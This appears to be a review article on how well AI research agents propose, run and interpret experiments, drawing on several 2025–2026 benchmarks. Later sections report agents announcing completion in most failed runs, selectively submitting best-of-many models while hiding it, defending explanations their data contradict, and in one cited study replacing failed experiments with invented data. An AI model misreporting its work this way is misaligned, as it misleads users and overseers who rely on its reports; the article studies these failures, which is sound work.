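| Model | Experiments proposed | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and not obvious |
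|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 415 | 194 | 126 |

Only 73 of the 415 experiments (18%) met both standards. About two-thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents also proposed similar ideas. For one paper, the four larger models began every run by proposing the same check of the same argument.

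Execution was rarely the problem. The separate agents delivered 412 of the 415 experiments, with a median working time of 12 minutes. The experiments GPT-6 Luna designed were sound as often as those GPT-6.1 Sol designed, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's. The same two models executed both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the design.

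A low pass rate can also reflect strict thresholds rather than poor ideas. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter thresholds than the two Claude models, and their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the Claude models. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold were still informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. The 936 agents' success rate of 22.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing how demanding their tests were.

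### Choosing which experiment to run

With a limited budget, an agent also has to predict which of its ideas will pay off. Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the result passed its threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, and an agent that always said 50% would score 0.25.

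The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five short descriptions, so the proposing agent gained no measurable advantage from having also read the code and searched the literature.

The agents' rankings were no more useful. The experiment they ranked first matched the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment they wrote down first did nearly as well as taking the one they ranked first. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and to prefer those likely to pass. Results passed for 47% of the experiments ranked first and 29% of those ranked last. An agent that chooses experiments this way will often confirm what it already expected.

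All of these labels come from language models, and the auditors had seen the results before they judged an experiment's value. Adding more AI judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study of nine model judges whose errors were so similar that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Kanke also had no human comparison, and researchers asked for five quick follow-ups might suggest many obvious ones too.

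### Letting the agent choose the question

Kanke's agents started from a paper that someone else had picked. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol only a broad area: societal problems that it could study with open data. The agent wrote at least 15 candidate questions in each run, had GPT-6 Astra criticize the best five, and chose one. Fujimura reported all five runs, so the results cannot have been inflated by people picking the best runs.

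Every run ended in a complete paper. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each first draft from its records and reproduced the reported numbers. Execution was easier because the agents had chosen their questions partly because they looked feasible. The reviewer's main criticisms were about what the results meant. One paper tested a correction on data that had little to correct, so its negative result was unsurprising. In another, much of the answer followed from the mathematics of the forecasts it studied.

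Two more AI reviewers, from different companies, read the final papers twice each. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that the paper's main answer could be partly predicted from the study's design. They considered most of the papers good enough for a workshop but none clearly good enough for a main conference, and they gave low marks for novelty. No human has graded the papers, and their subjects, such as wetlands and tree cover, are outside machine learning.

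The agent's choices also depended heavily on a sentence or two written by a person. Fujimura revised the instructions repeatedly over 13 earlier runs. When the area was computer science, seven of one agent's 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. Fujimura suspects the agent took these topics from the storage and computing limits on its own run. After he replaced the area with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift. The agents soon converged again within the new area, and four of the five final papers used the same kind of satellite data.

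### How moderate scores become rare successes

Older agents had much more trouble with execution. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 influential AI papers. Each task gives the agent a research question and incomplete code, and the agent has to design an experiment, write the missing code, run it and analyze the results. Agents scored between 20% and 35% on single aspects such as the design or the correctness of the code, and completed the whole experiment in 0.5% of cases. The benchmark first appeared in May 2025, so these agents are several generations old.

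Multiplication shows how a score of 0.5% can follow from scores that are much higher. Suppose an experiment has four steps, and an agent has a 27% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all four right is

0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%. The close match is partly luck, because the benchmark's scores can include partial credit and four is only a plausible number of steps.

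The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on the next. This is rarely true of real projects. The agent would complete 27% of 100 tasks if it got every step right on the same 27 easy ones, but none if its successes on different steps always fell on different tasks. A mistake can also spread to later steps, because code that correctly implements a flawed design is still the wrong program.

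An agent is more likely to finish a task correctly if it notices and fixes its mistakes. Without fixes, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each of ten steps finishes correctly about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If it catches and fixes half of its errors, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and its chance of finishing correctly rises to about 60%.

Because errors compound across steps, modest progress on each step makes the improvement on whole tasks look dramatic. Gusev and Bernal Neira report scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, though Astra's score comes from its developer. If every task had ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 79% to 96% would be enough to produce that difference.

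Newer agents still fall just short of completing many projects. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 97 workflows from chemistry, materials science and biology, with the question, data and required files all fixed. In one task, the agent must measure how cells close a wound in 18 microscope images, then deliver the program, two tables, two plots and a report. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 87.9% of the available points on average but fully completed only 20 of the 97 tasks (21%). If each task had 12 equally weighted requirements, and the agent met each one independently 87.9% of the time, it would also complete about 21% of the tasks.

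But independence can't explain every gap. On the six electrochemistry tasks, the best average score was 94.9%, but no agent completed any of them. The agents may have kept missing the same kind of requirement, or the grading may have been unusually strict.

### Experiments that cannot answer the question

An agent can complete every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to rediscover findings from 30 published papers about how language models behave. The agents received the question, the datasets and the metrics, but had to design the experiment and draw the conclusion themselves.

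A language model split each agent's conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the published findings. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match, recall is the share of the published findings that it recovers, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 50% and a recall of 40% give an F1 of about 44%. The last four columns of the table divide each agent's incorrect claims into types.

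| Agent | F1 | Contradicts the finding | Unrelated to the question | Too general | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 41.9 | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 37.9 | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 31.9 | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

To locate the mistakes, Wang and colleagues gave a language model the full log, the original paper and the correct findings. The model traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error began: planning, implementation, execution or forming a conclusion. The researchers then checked its answers. In all four agents, most errors began in planning or in forming a conclusion.

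The agents made a planning error in a task about racial bias in medicine. The original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, added back a single label and compared the model's predictions for different labels. The agents added labels without first removing the other clues to race. If a note already reveals a patient's race, changing the label may have little effect on the predictions of even a strongly biased model. Two agents scored zero on this task, and none exceeded 34.2.

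FIRE-Bench probably overstates the share of planning errors. The researchers picked papers whose experiments need little computing, so execution was easy. Assigning each mistake to the stage where it first appears also hides later ones, so the results don't show whether an agent with a bad plan would have misread good results. On five additional tasks about neural networks, some of which needed more computing, the main source of failure was implementation and execution. Wang and colleagues ran most of the tests in August 2025, and newer models may plan better.

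### When the data disagree

To test interpretation on its own, researchers would give an agent sound results that contradict its hypothesis and see whether it changes its mind. Most of the available evidence instead comes from agents interpreting their own results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which found untested claims in about half of the reasoning records it examined. The agents rarely revised a belief when evidence contradicted it, but such records can be incomplete and may omit some changes of mind.

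Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention Eulig's (2026) related finding that research agents may defend an explanation their own data contradict. In the film-review example, the agent attributes the classifier's errors to its failure to recognize misspelled words. The agent corrects every spelling, but the classifier's errors remain. It should then drop the explanation, or at least test another. An agent that defends the explanation might write that the effect of spelling is real but "masked by noise", which makes the claim almost impossible to disprove.

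In one well-documented case from Fujimura's runs, the agent tested whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns, beyond what maps of terrain and surface water already provide. As a control, it shuffled the satellite data, which should have destroyed any useful information, but the shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for deciding when an improvement counted, but its first draft reported the improvement without applying that rule.

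After the reviewing agent objected, the author changed its conclusion to say that the benefit was not established. The author had planned the right control and could understand the objection, but it had not drawn that conclusion unprompted. A single case can't show how common this is, though across the five runs the agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part.

Agents can also present favorable evidence selectively. In Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), another study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow. The agents' records showed that they knew what they were doing, so misunderstanding the evidence is a poor explanation for their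 behavior.

### 641 failed runs that announced completion

Users often read only the final message of an agent's run. FrontierChallenge checked these messages in 970 runs of Claude Code, using ten models from different developers. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (76%) ended with a claim that the work was complete, compared with 90% of the 121 runs that passed.

The announcement was therefore almost useless as a sign of success. About 750 runs ended with one, of which roughly 109 had passed:

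109 / 750 ≈ 14.5%.

Without reading the message at all, a user would know that 12.5% of runs passed.

These figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The researchers searched for certain words, so a message that announced completion and then listed a missing plot could still count. In many of the failed runs, the agents had also done most of the work. Agents announced completion less often in runs that scored below 50 points (61%), which suggests that they could tell to some extent when a run had gone badly.

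*Experience Rot* (2026) suggests that outdated experience is one reason agents falsely announce success. It tested agents on tasks simpler than research, such as scheduling, when their stored experience of their tools was out of date. In one set of conditions, the agents reported the task as done at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs.

Whether the agent looked at its own work made an enormous difference. In one group of 350 runs, 281 began by using a tool in the outdated way:

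| After the outdated step | Runs | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read back the result | 97 | 94 |
| The agent did not read it back | 184 | 1 |

The agents chose whether to check, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But most of the agents that checked evidently noticed the error and fixed it, while those that didn't check reported success without seeing the result. Research results are much harder to check than a calendar entry, because rereading a results file does not reveal that the experiment lacked a control.

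### Four explanations

Weak ideas partly explain agents' poor results. Newer agents can run small experiments reliably, but most of their ideas are obvious or of little value. Yet better ideas are not always enough. In ResearchGym, agents still failed to beat any baseline after the researchers told them the central idea of a successful method.

A clear target seems to help more. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a Google system that improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, the same model that wrote the two rejected NeurIPS papers. Nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted human ones. The system was given datasets and automatic scoring for each problem, and most of the results come from its developers. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8's coding ability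 held back the NeurIPS papers.

Compounding errors explain why long projects fail more often than their individual steps and why a 12-minute experiment usually works, but not why agents leave out controls or report success at the end of so many failed runs.

Poor use of evidence fits those failures better, but that term covers several weaknesses. An AI judge in FrontierChallenge rated agents' working process on six qualities, each from 1 to 4. Agents did best, or nearly best, at keeping their statements faithful to what they had observed, and worst at recognizing the limits of a result and reasoning about failures. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 3.95 on the first and 3.51 on the second. An agent like this would report the 91% correctly but overstate what it shows. The differences are modest, and the company that designed the scoring also built one of the models tested.

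The remaining explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. MLR-Bench suggests this as a possible reason why Claude Code replaced failed experiments with invented data. It would also explain why models from many companies falsely announce success, and why agents have little reason to run a control that might undermine their paper's findings. But none of these studies tested the explanation by changing how a model was trained. An agent that never checked its output would also announce success, because it would not know that it had failed.

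To test directly whether credit for honest reports of failure changes what agents claim, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks and give only one copy that credit. Rewards given during a project only hint at what such a test would show. The 936 agents received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, and many were open about their mistakes, but most of their abstracts with null results still claimed too much.
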